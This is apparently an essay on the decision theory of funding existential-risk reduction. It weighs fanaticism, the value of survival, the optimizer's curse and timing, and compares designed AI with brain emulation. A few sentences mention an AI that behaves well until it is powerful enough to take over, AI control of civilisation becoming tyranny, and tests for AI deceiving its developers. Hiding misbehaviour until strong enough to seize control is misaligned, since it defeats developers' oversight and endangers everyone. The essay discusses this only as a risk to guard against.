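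A threshold for ignoring small probabilities can also keep a group from acting when its combined effect would be large. Suppose ten million donors each have a one-in-100-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so that together they have about a 10% chance. If they all ignore chances below one in a million, nobody gives. They could apply the threshold to the whole group's effect, but then each donor has to decide which group to count. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that people can discount small probabilities and still care about the far future, according to a *Summary* of the paper.

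Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, so that extra centuries of flourishing add less and less. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would already be close to the limit. Then a coin toss that gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails is better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. A limit on total value also makes our choices depend on places we can't affect. For example, ending extreme poverty on Earth would be worth almost nothing if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies.

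A lower limit on value is even harder to defend than an upper one, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. But someone who sets only an upper limit would let a tiny chance of vast suffering decide the comparison. A failed transition to either designed AI or emulation might be worse than extinction, so this person could end up choosing whichever path has the slightly smaller chance of the worst imaginable outcome.

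### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the reckless conclusion. In his main example, someone can give $2,000 to a charity that is certain to prevent one death from malaria, or to research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. He thinks the research is the better choice, however small the chance. He admits this seems absurd, but he distrusts the intuition because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with 1 in a million. This is a reason to doubt the intuition against fanaticism, but it isn't evidence that fanaticism is right.

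His most original argument concerns things that neither choice affects. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and thinks a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain. The total value of the world also depends on how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, which this person is extremely unsure about. Saving one life raises the total to a given level only if everything else falls short of that level by no more than one life. If the uncertainty is wide enough, such a small shortfall is less likely than a larger one that the gamble pays off and covers. The gamble then has at least as good a chance as the sure thing of reaching any given level, and a better chance for some levels, so the person has to prefer it.

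But the person also knows that they would stop preferring the gamble if archaeologists worked out exactly how life went in the Indus Valley, whatever the findings were. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. The person could avoid this by letting the facts about the Indus Valley affect which choice is better, but that is strange too, since neither choice changes those facts.

The argument requires a lot of uncertainty. In Wilkinson's example of a suitable distribution, the spread has to be at least the certain benefit divided by the gamble's probability of paying off, which here means a million lives. Extreme values also have to remain fairly likely. Wilkinson grants that someone may know too much about an ancient civilisation to be this uncertain. But he cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that we are uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets for the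 argument to apply to chances of one in a billion or more, and probably to smaller ones. If Tarsney is right, even people who reject fanaticism may have to take the grant's three chances in a million seriously. The $2,000 donor's chance is below one in a billion, so the case for counting it is weaker.

Accepting fanaticism also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas describe a gamble with a one-half chance of one payoff, a one-quarter chance of a larger one, and so on without end. They make each payoff so large that the chance of getting it is better than having the previous payoff for certain. The gamble is then better than any of its possible results, so whatever someone wins, they would rather trade it for another try at the gamble.

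Reckless people will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. They could spend nearly all of a civilisation's resources looking for infinite value that they are almost sure doesn't exist, even if those resources could have built a utopia. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping humanity survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue infinite value anyway, if it is possible at all. This helps when comparing survival with extinction, but not much when choosing between two paths that humanity might survive, because nobody knows which gives the better chance of infinite value.

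Being unsure whether fanaticism is true may not avoid the problem either. If people use expected utility to weigh rival moral theories, as they do for uncertain outcomes, then even slight confidence in a reckless theory makes their overall preferences reckless. Beckstead and Thomas think this could equally be an objection to this way of handling moral uncertainty. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

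### How much is survival worth?

All this matters less if the stakes are smaller than they seem. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should usually place a lower value on reducing it. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and that each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

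*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a funder removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth *v*, and the expected future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. Together these are worth *v* ÷ *r*, so the gain is

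*fr* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *fv*

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century whether that risk is 20% or 0.2%, and removing all of it is worth one century. When the risk is higher, removing a tenth of it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but humanity can expect to last for less time afterwards, and these two effects cancel out.

If the funder removes a fixed amount of risk instead of a fraction, the work is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005*v* when it is 20%. Growth in the value of later centuries also adds little when the risk is high. Even if a century's value grows with the square of its number, so that the hundredth century from now is worth ten thousand times as much as this one, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth only 4.5*v*, because humanity will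 probably not last long enough to benefit from the growth.

To have an even chance of lasting the billion years assumed in the earlier discussion of *Astronomical Waste*, humanity would therefore need an extinction risk of only about seven in 100 million per century. If survivors could expect only 500 years, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would justify a delay of about five years instead of ten million.

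### Does the risk fall after the transition?

Thorstad thinks the best way for pessimists to defend a very high value for risk reduction is to assume that humanity is in a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls sharply. The next table gives his results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
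|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

He compares this to someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and can expect a long life if they survive. They have good reason to spend a lot on safety. But if the danger lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day.

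To compare paths, we need to know which technology would make later centuries safer. A constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe on every path, so it helps to separate the risk of the transition from the risk in each century afterwards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designed AI carries a 30% transition risk but lowers later risk to 0.1% per century, while emulation carries a 10% transition risk and leaves later risk at 1%. Counting from the century of the transition, survivors can expect 1,000 centuries on the first path and 100 on the second. If each century is worth *v*, the designed AI path is worth 0.7 × 1,000*v* = 700*v*, and the emulation path is worth 0.9 × 100*v* = 90*v*.

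Emulation would need a later risk of about 0.13% per century to match designed AI. A difference of 0.03 percentage points per century therefore cancels a 20-point advantage during the transition. People have argued in detail about how dangerous each transition would be, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate the risk per century a thousand years later to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and it is hard to see how they could.

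If later risk is the same on both paths, Thorstad's challenge doesn't affect their ranking. A shorter future lowers the value of steering and preparation in the same proportion, so a funder choosing between them can ignore the challenge. But it could change whether either is a better use of money than relieving poverty.

One reason to expect risk to fall is that humanity will become wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped and Ord has argued. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce risk enough. Several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so their concern for human survival would grow at most twentyfold if they cared about everyone on Earth and not just their own citizens. Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people care less about extra consumption as they get richer and spend more on safety. Thorstad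 objects that risk in this model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it.

He sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This argument matters most here because, if it is right, designed AI could end the dangerous period by itself, while emulation would do so only if the emulations built such an AI or imposed a lasting halt. But the AI would have to be very capable and well-behaved to keep risk low for thousands of years, and the same control could become a permanent tyranny.

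One reply to Thorstad is that we don't need to be confident that risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk falls from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and a 90% chance that it never falls. If it falls, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 200*v*. The expected value is therefore about 20*v*, which is 200 times what it would be if risk were certain to stay high. This reply is good as long as the chance is around 10%, or even 1%. If it relies on a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future lasting 10²⁰ centuries, it is only as convincing as the case for fanaticism.

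The same post argues that constant risk might be much lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, thinks is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and at a tenth of that rate 10,000. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is 5,500 years, the same as for a constant risk of about 0.018% a year. The lower risk makes the future more valuable, but people who make this reply have to give up the claim that existential risk will stay high. Thorstad makes further objections in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), where he argues that correcting three common errors lowers the value of reducing risk well below leading estimates.

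### Why the best-looking path will probably disappoint

Even when no probability is tiny, the path with the highest estimated value is probably worth less than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, because choosing the highest estimate favours those that are too high.

*Optimizer's curse*, an article on a forum site, repeats Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error that has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that much. With four options, as in a comparison of four technologies, the expected disappointment is 1.03. It shrinks as the true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction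 replaced some wrong numbers in the original paper but did not change this result.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the analyst believed about options of this kind before seeing the estimate. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and the estimate *x* has an error with standard deviation *s*, the corrected value is

*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*²)

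when both distributions are normal. Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates the value of a speculative path at 10 with an error of 3, and the value of a better-understood path at 4 with an error of 1. The first estimate shrinks to 1 + 9 × 1/10 = 1.9, and the second to 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5. The better-understood path is now ahead. The estimate for the speculative path would have had to be above 16 to keep it in first place.

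If the errors had been equal, both estimates would have shrunk but stayed in the same order. The correction therefore matters most when the analyst understands some paths much less well than others, as seems likely with emulation and atomically precise manufacturing.

The result also depends on the prior. If the values of different paths vary widely, with a standard deviation above about 1.7 instead of 1, the speculative path stays ahead. The estimate of 10 is some evidence for this wider spread, since it is nearly three standard deviations above what we would expect under the original prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from how a group of options compare. This works well for a company with hundreds of past projects, but there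 are only four technologies here, and nobody has yet seen how any of them turns out.

### Can scepticism stop tiny chances from winning?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used similar reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued that donors who rely entirely on explicit calculations often make a fundamental mistake. According to a reader's summary, *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, he concluded that it is wrong to rely on rough estimates without preferring the better-grounded ones, and that the necessary Bayesian adjustment is usually too difficult to write down as a formula. He also saw this as a defence against arguments that promise enormous benefits on thin evidence.

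The formula above shows how such a defence could work. Suppose the error is always as large as the estimate. With the same prior as before, a claim of 10 then shrinks to 1.09 and a claim of 1,000 shrinks to 1.001, so the more extravagant claim does not raise the path's estimated value.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) questions how far this kind of correction can go. His dialogue continues a story by Bostrom in which a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and promises 10¹⁸ happy days in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the stranger is honest is one in 10¹⁶, so the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days and he accepts.

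Suppose Pascal now allows for mistakes in his estimates. Half of all such muggers have a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a one-in-10²⁰ chance, but he can't tell them apart and guesses at random. When he guesses the higher chance, he overestimates the average by a factor of two, so he should turn down an offer that seems to be worth one and a half wallets but accept one that seems to be worth a hundred. When he guesses the lower chance, he underestimates the average by a factor of 5,000. Oddly, if an offer looks worthwhile, he should be more willing to accept it from a mugger who seems less honest, because that mugger had to promise more to make it look that way.

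Russell also tries a more realistic model, in which the plausible true chances centre on one in 10¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the errors in Pascal's estimates have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of one in a trillion by 225, which seems to be a mistake. Averaging over the possible true chances in his model raises the estimate by a factor of about 2.6, because the few cases where the true chance is much higher dominate the average. Correcting for error would then protect Pascal even less than Russell suggests, though in either version a large enough promised reward still outweighs its low probability.

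The two examples differ mainly in their priors. The first uses a narrow prior, under which a true value of 1,000 is 999 standard deviations above the mean, so the analyst has practically ruled it out before looking at any evidence. Russell's prior covers many orders of magnitude. A narrow prior seems reasonable for how much a research grant can change the future, since people have long experience of what grants achieve. It is harder to justify for the value of humanity's survival, since humanity could last a few centuries or millions of them. A funder therefore has more reason to doubt a large estimate of a grant's effect than a large estimate of the future it might affect.

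The optimizer's curse applies even without explicit numbers. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) points out that donors who compare charities informally are also uncertain, possibly biased, and looking for the best option. A funder who judges emulation by a general feeling will tend to be too optimistic for the same reason.

### Which differences survive a change of inputs?

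A funder can replace each uncertain number with a range and see whether the answer changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that designed AI has a 70–95% chance of arriving first and emulation a 2–20% chance. If catastrophe would destroy the same amount of value on both paths, lowering the risk of the designed AI path by one percentage point is worth between 3.5 and 47.5 times as much as doing the same for the emulation path. Preparing for designed AI is the better choice throughout the range, even if each point costs three times as much. The result doesn't depend on how risky either path is.

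Steering towards emulation does much worse on this test. If the risk of catastrophe is between 10% and 50% on the designed AI path and between 5% and 45% on the emulation path, emulation could be up to 45 points safer or up to 35 points more dangerous. At the midpoints of these ranges, emulation is five points safer, but the funder doesn't know whether steering would help or do harm.

The advantage of preparing for designed AI is also limited. If survivors on the emulation path could expect a future 50 times as valuable as survivors on the designed AI path, preparing for emulation would be worth more per point anywhere in those ranges. So the funder needs a separate reason to think that the two futures are roughly similar in value, or that the designed AI future is more valuable.

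Another check is to remove every outcome with a probability below, say, one in a million and recalculate the ranking. If the order changes, the original ranking depended on outcomes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Suppose emulation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a future worth 10²⁰ units. This adds 100 million to the value of its path, while everything else in the comparison is worth at most 100. But someone could just as easily propose that designed AI has a two-in-a-trillion chance of leading to the same future, which would put it about 100 million ahead. Even someone willing to let tiny chances of enormous value decide the ranking would need some evidence for preferring one of these guesses to the other.

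## When is it better to learn more, or to spread effort, before choosing a path?

A funder who doesn't trust the estimates behind a ranking can try to improve them before committing any money. This helps only if better estimates might change the choice and the funded work will still be useful after the wait. The funder could also divide the money between paths, which makes sense if extra money does less and less good on each one.

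### What is better information worth?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can afford to prepare for only one of two technologies. Preparing for A is worth 10 if A comes first, which has a 90% chance. Preparing for B is worth 40 if B comes first, which has a 10% chance. Preparing for the technology that doesn't come first is worth nothing. A funder who has to choose now should prepare for A, because doing so has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 0.1 × 40 = 4 for B.

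If the funder could learn the order before choosing, they would always prepare for the right technology, and the expected value would be 9 + 4 = 13. Perfect knowledge of the order is therefore worth 4, a gain that decision theorists call the value of information. Waiting for that knowledge is better than choosing now only if the delay destroys less than 4/13, or 30.8%, of the work's value. If each year of delay destroys a tenth of the remaining value, waiting is better for delays of up to about three and a half years.

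Most studies are less reliable than that. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of identifying the right technology, whichever one is coming. A funder who follows it gets 80% of 13, or 10.4. The study is worth 1.4, and waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay destroys less than 13.5% of the work's value. A study that is right less than 69% of the time is worth nothing, because the funder would do better to ignore it and prepare for A.

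Learning a fact for certain may not help the funder decide. If the funder learned that preparing for B was worth 80 instead of 40, its expected value would be 8, and preparing for A would still be the better choice. But if they learned that B had a 25% chance of coming first, preparing for B would have an expected value of 10, and preparing for A only 7.5. In this case, the funder should pay for better forecasts of which will come first before paying for a better estimate of the value of preparing for B, unless that estimate might turn out to be above 90.

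Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that governments can't wait until they know when transformative AI will arrive. He expects the uncertainty to last until the technology is almost here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. If the only way to know for certain which technology comes first is to wait and see, nobody can gain the full 4 points. A funder can still spend money and time to improve its guess.

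### Which work should come early?

Some work loses more value than other work when it is postponed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord says the main reason to wait is "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant problems poorly and so may work on the wrong ones. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then find that policy would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

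Other kinds of work are worth more if they come early. It is better to correct a field's direction before people have built up the wrong skills. Education is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Recruits bring in more recruits, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has many sequential stages, so adding people at the end doesn't speed it up much. He is least sure about this last reason, because he doesn't know how many years ahead such research has to start. The business examples he knows of suggest a couple of years at most.

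Nearsightedness is less of a problem for people building up money, political influence and committed supporters, because they can use these on whichever risk turns out to matter. A funder who does this can decide between A and B later. Ord makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives a new field enough credibility to attract researchers.

When he wrote the essay, surveys of experts suggested that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If general AI is now five to ten years away, as the 2026 analysis of emulation funding estimates, the case for growth is weaker. To turn one hour into a hundred, a movement would have to grow by about 17% a year over thirty years, but by 58% a year over ten. At the 10–25% a year that MacAskill and Taylor estimate for the effective altruism community, one hour becomes roughly three to nine hours in ten years. That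 is still a good gain, but it may not make up for ten years without direct work.

Ord later added the neglect argument for early research, which is that extra work does more good if a risk arrives before many people have worked on it. He credits the argument to a colleague, and Cotton-Barratt (2015) quantified it in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*.

He compares AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. In his first model, the value of work on early AI relative to late AI is

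(probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work if soon ÷ relevance if later) × (total work done if later ÷ total work done if soon)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio. Their median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. On these figures, work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

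His second model is based on growth instead, and assumes that adding 1% to all the work anyone has done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The value of extra work then depends on how much work people have already done, which the researchers estimate is three times as much for late AI. Work on early AI is therefore worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on late AI. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to be wrong in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies between them.

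Cotton-Barratt had only five to eight estimates of each ratio, and they varied widely. The first model's result ranges from 0.12 to 153 when the most extreme estimates are combined. He noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the choice, and that people might narrow the range by telling each other their reasons. A few conversations cost little money and cause almost no delay, so they could easily be worth having before a large grant.

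### Long and short warnings

Preparation can wait for a warning only if the warning comes early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose preparation for B takes six years, and its stages can't overlap. If clear signs appear ten years before B arrives, the funder can wait for them. If they appear only one year before, five years of work have to be finished before anyone knows that B is coming.

Brain emulation will probably give a long warning, since researchers expect to emulate worms, flies and mice before humans. Snodin's advice to monitor nanotechnology carefully while keeping early work small suits such a technology. Suppose B has a 10% chance of coming first, monitoring detects it in time in 80% of those cases, and false alarms are as common as true ones. A funder who waits for an alarm then pays for preparation 16% of the time, and the preparation is useful in half of those cases.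 If the funder pays now, the preparation has only a 10% chance of being useful. Monitoring also costs money, but probably much less than preparation.

Designed AI may come more suddenly. In the online discussion of *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reader asked whether Cotton-Barratt was assuming a sudden jump in AI's abilities, since otherwise there might be unambiguous signposts along the way. Signposts are useful only if people agree they have passed one. Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that existing AI already counts as artificial general intelligence. He sets the bar somewhat higher but accepts that this is debatable. A funder who had planned to begin safety research when general AI arrived would now have to decide whether it already had.

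Governments might get more warning time by limiting how quickly people adopt a technology. In the model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), slow adoption gives people time to learn whether the technology is harmful and to reduce the harm, which may be harder once the technology is widely used. Slower adoption wouldn't help much with a danger that appears only at full scale, such as a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over.

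For designed AI, we should therefore start now on work that has many stages and can't be hurried, such as the institutions and treaties that Ord recommended in his interview with Wiblin. For emulation, paying a few people to watch the field and draft plans may be enough for now.

### Dividing a budget

In the first example, the funder could prepare for only one technology. If they can divide the money, the best split depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful.

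With constant returns, each dollar spent on a path does as much good as the one before. Spending the whole budget on A is worth 9, spending it all on B is worth 4, and splitting it equally is worth 6.5, so the funder should spend everything on A. Uncertainty about which technology will come first is not by itself a reason to spread the money.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the money adds the same amount of value, so the second million does as much good as the next two million together. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the option's expected weight (its probability multiplied by its leverage) divided by the amount already spent on it. The weights are 9 for A and 4 for B. If A gets a share *x* of the budget, the best split is where an extra dollar is worth the same on both:

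9 ÷ *x* = 4 ÷ (1 − *x*)

This gives 69% to A and 31% to B, in proportion to their weights.

Cotton-Barratt defends logarithmic returns to effort for problems whose difficulty is unknown even to within a factor of ten. He supposes that a problem takes a fixed amount of effort to solve. If nobody knows that amount, it is roughly as likely to be between 10 and 20 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 2,000. If it must be between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling of effort within that range therefore adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success.

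This reasoning fails if people know more about the problem. If a project needs 1,000 researcher-years of routine work as well as an uncertain discovery, the first 999 can't complete it. If a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success jumps when the effort reaches that amount. The model fits research on aligning AI with human values fairly well, but it fits scanning a human brain badly, because most of that work is routine and engineers can estimate its size.

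In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole research fields. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, though he accepts that there may be other causes. The usual explanation for diminishing returns is that researchers solve the easiest problems first. A forum post, *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, objects that this explanation largely assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that some lines of research are far more promising than others.

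Returns may also fall more slowly in a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that counted leading contributors and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones. He isn't sure this count measures progress well. With square-root returns, the best split in the example is about 84% for A and 16% for B. How quickly returns fall can therefore matter as much as the probabilities, and hardly anyone has measured this for work on existential risk.

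### When should a small funder concentrate?

The 69% and 31% apply to everyone's combined spending on the two technologies, not to each funder's own budget.

Suppose returns are logarithmic and other people are already spending $90 million on A and $10 million on B. The value of an extra million is proportional to 9/90 = 0.1 for A and 4/10 = 0.4 for B. A funder with $5 million should spend all of it on B, although A is nine times as likely to come first. An extra million is worth the same on either path only when spending on B reaches $40 million, so even a funder with $30 million should give it all to B. If others were spending $20 million on A and $30 million on B instead, the funder with $5 million should put everything into A.

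Fixed costs are another reason to concentrate effort. If a useful study of emulation policy takes three full-time researchers two years, a funder who can pay for only one of them may achieve nothing. Unless someone else pays for the other two, that money is better spent on A.

Small funders can overfund a neglected path if they all respond to the same gap at once. If seven funders with $10 million each see that B is neglected and all give to it, spending on B rises to $80 million, when the best share of the new total would be about $52 million. They can avoid this by telling each other their plans. Money that others will spend later also counts, but only if it arrives before the technology does. Much of the future funding for emulation may therefore be irrelevant if emulation comes surprisingly early.

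### A rule that needs fewer estimates

A funder may not be able to estimate these weights at all. Differential technological development seems to offer a simpler rule. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies" (quoted in Nielsen). He gave special priority to technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

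Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to make this usable by governments and research funders. Their model is clean energy, where investment in low-emission technologies has reduced the harm from fossil fuels. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, distinguishes three kinds of protective technology in a related book chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, as carbon capture does for a power station. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines against an engineered virus, reduce the harm without changing its source. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. People who want emulation to come before designed AI are in effect proposing emulation as a substitute.

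The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and his co-authors conclude that both are sometimes possible. The original version of their paper proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. The abstract as revised in December 2023 more modestly presents the approach as one way to generate options, which people should then judge more broadly.

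Sandberg thinks that speeding up protective technologies is often easier than delaying dangerous ones. A protective project can go ahead with the support of one funder, but a ban can fail if a single developer ignores it. Bans have worked best when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Frontier AI currently needs large data centres, but many people want it and many companies and countries are developing it.

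### What counts as protective?

Nielsen's main objection is that people often can't agree on which technologies are dangerous. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one might be more willing to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might give governments and companies a way to control people. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Thoughtful people have told Nielsen that the answer in such cases is obvious, but they gave him different answers.

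Sandberg also doubts that anyone can predict the long-run effects of new technologies, which the rule requires. People can easily see that fire-resistant building materials make them safer because those materials already exist. As an example of how badly prediction can fail, he cites the Soviet censors who let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to develop stealth aircraft. He thinks prediction is more reliable when the danger comes from a defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, people could tell that nuclear weapons would be exceptionally destructive before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

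*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that people can try to move the balance towards defence without first settling which side is ahead. "Offense-defense balance" can refer to the amount of damage, the cost of attacking or several other things. The paper's approach helps when the current balance is uncertain, but not when people disagree about which way a technology would move it, as they do with a missile shield.

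Moving the balance towards defence may also not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technologies while regulating AI only lightly, because the defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. One engineered pandemic could be fatal even if defences against everything else were excellent.

### Does the rule avoid expected values or hide them?

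Developing a technology that lowers the risk on one path and does no harm on any other raises expected value whatever the probabilities are. New encryption that quantum computers can't break is close to this, and Sandberg considers it a clear example of the approach. We can tell that it makes people safer without knowing when quantum computers will arrive. But a funder choosing between encryption and vaccines still needs some idea of how much good each would do.

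If a technology lowers one risk and raises another, the rule doesn't even settle whether to support it. Suppose a technology lowers the risk by one percentage point if A comes first and raises it by five points if B does. With a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, it lowers the total risk by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points. If the chances are 80% and 20%, it raises the total by 0.2 points. Calling this technology "protective" therefore assumes something about how likely each path is. Emulation research raises the same difficulty, because it might also help people build neuromorphic AI.

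Speeding up all technology might even be safer than choosing a path. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a model in which small organisations use technology some years behind that of large ones, and the danger comes from the small ones. Faster science widens the gap, so defences improve relative to threats, even if science produces more ways to attack than to defend. With a 20-year lag, for instance, the technology of large organisations is 1.5 times as advanced as that of small ones if science grows by 2% a year, and 2.2 times if it grows by 4%. The advantage shrinks if AI gives small organisations quicker access to new discoveries, and the ratio in the model doesn't include attacks by large organisations, such as governments at war.

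The case for delaying dangerous technologies depends on more unstated estimates than the case for speeding up protective ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models fixed rules for slowing AI, including a ceiling on risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main estimate, the ceiling raises the risk of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, though such comparisons depend partly on how the model defines the hazard. When research is less productive, the ceiling has to slow development more, and a lower monthly risk that lasts for many more months can add up to a greater total risk. Someone who supports the ceiling because it seems cautious is therefore relying on an estimate of how productive safety research is.

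The other technologies also keep advancing during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests slowing all the risky ones together, so that delaying superintelligence doesn't let advanced nanotechnology arrive first. If countries can't coordinate well enough to do that, an extra year of delay for AI might still help, according to the paper, because AI probably carries the largest step risk. The paper advises against delays of hundreds of years, because the other technologies would probably arrive in the meantime. This advice is sensible, but it comes from comparing the sizes of several risks, and the rule was supposed to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

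Sandberg thinks the approach is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often mixed. Designed AI and emulation are both general-purpose technologies. The approach is much better suited to choosing projects within a path, such as tests that show whether an AI is deceiving its developers, or secure storage that prevents people from copying an emulated mind without permission. Even these projects need checking from time to time, as Nielsen recommends, by people with different views of the technology.
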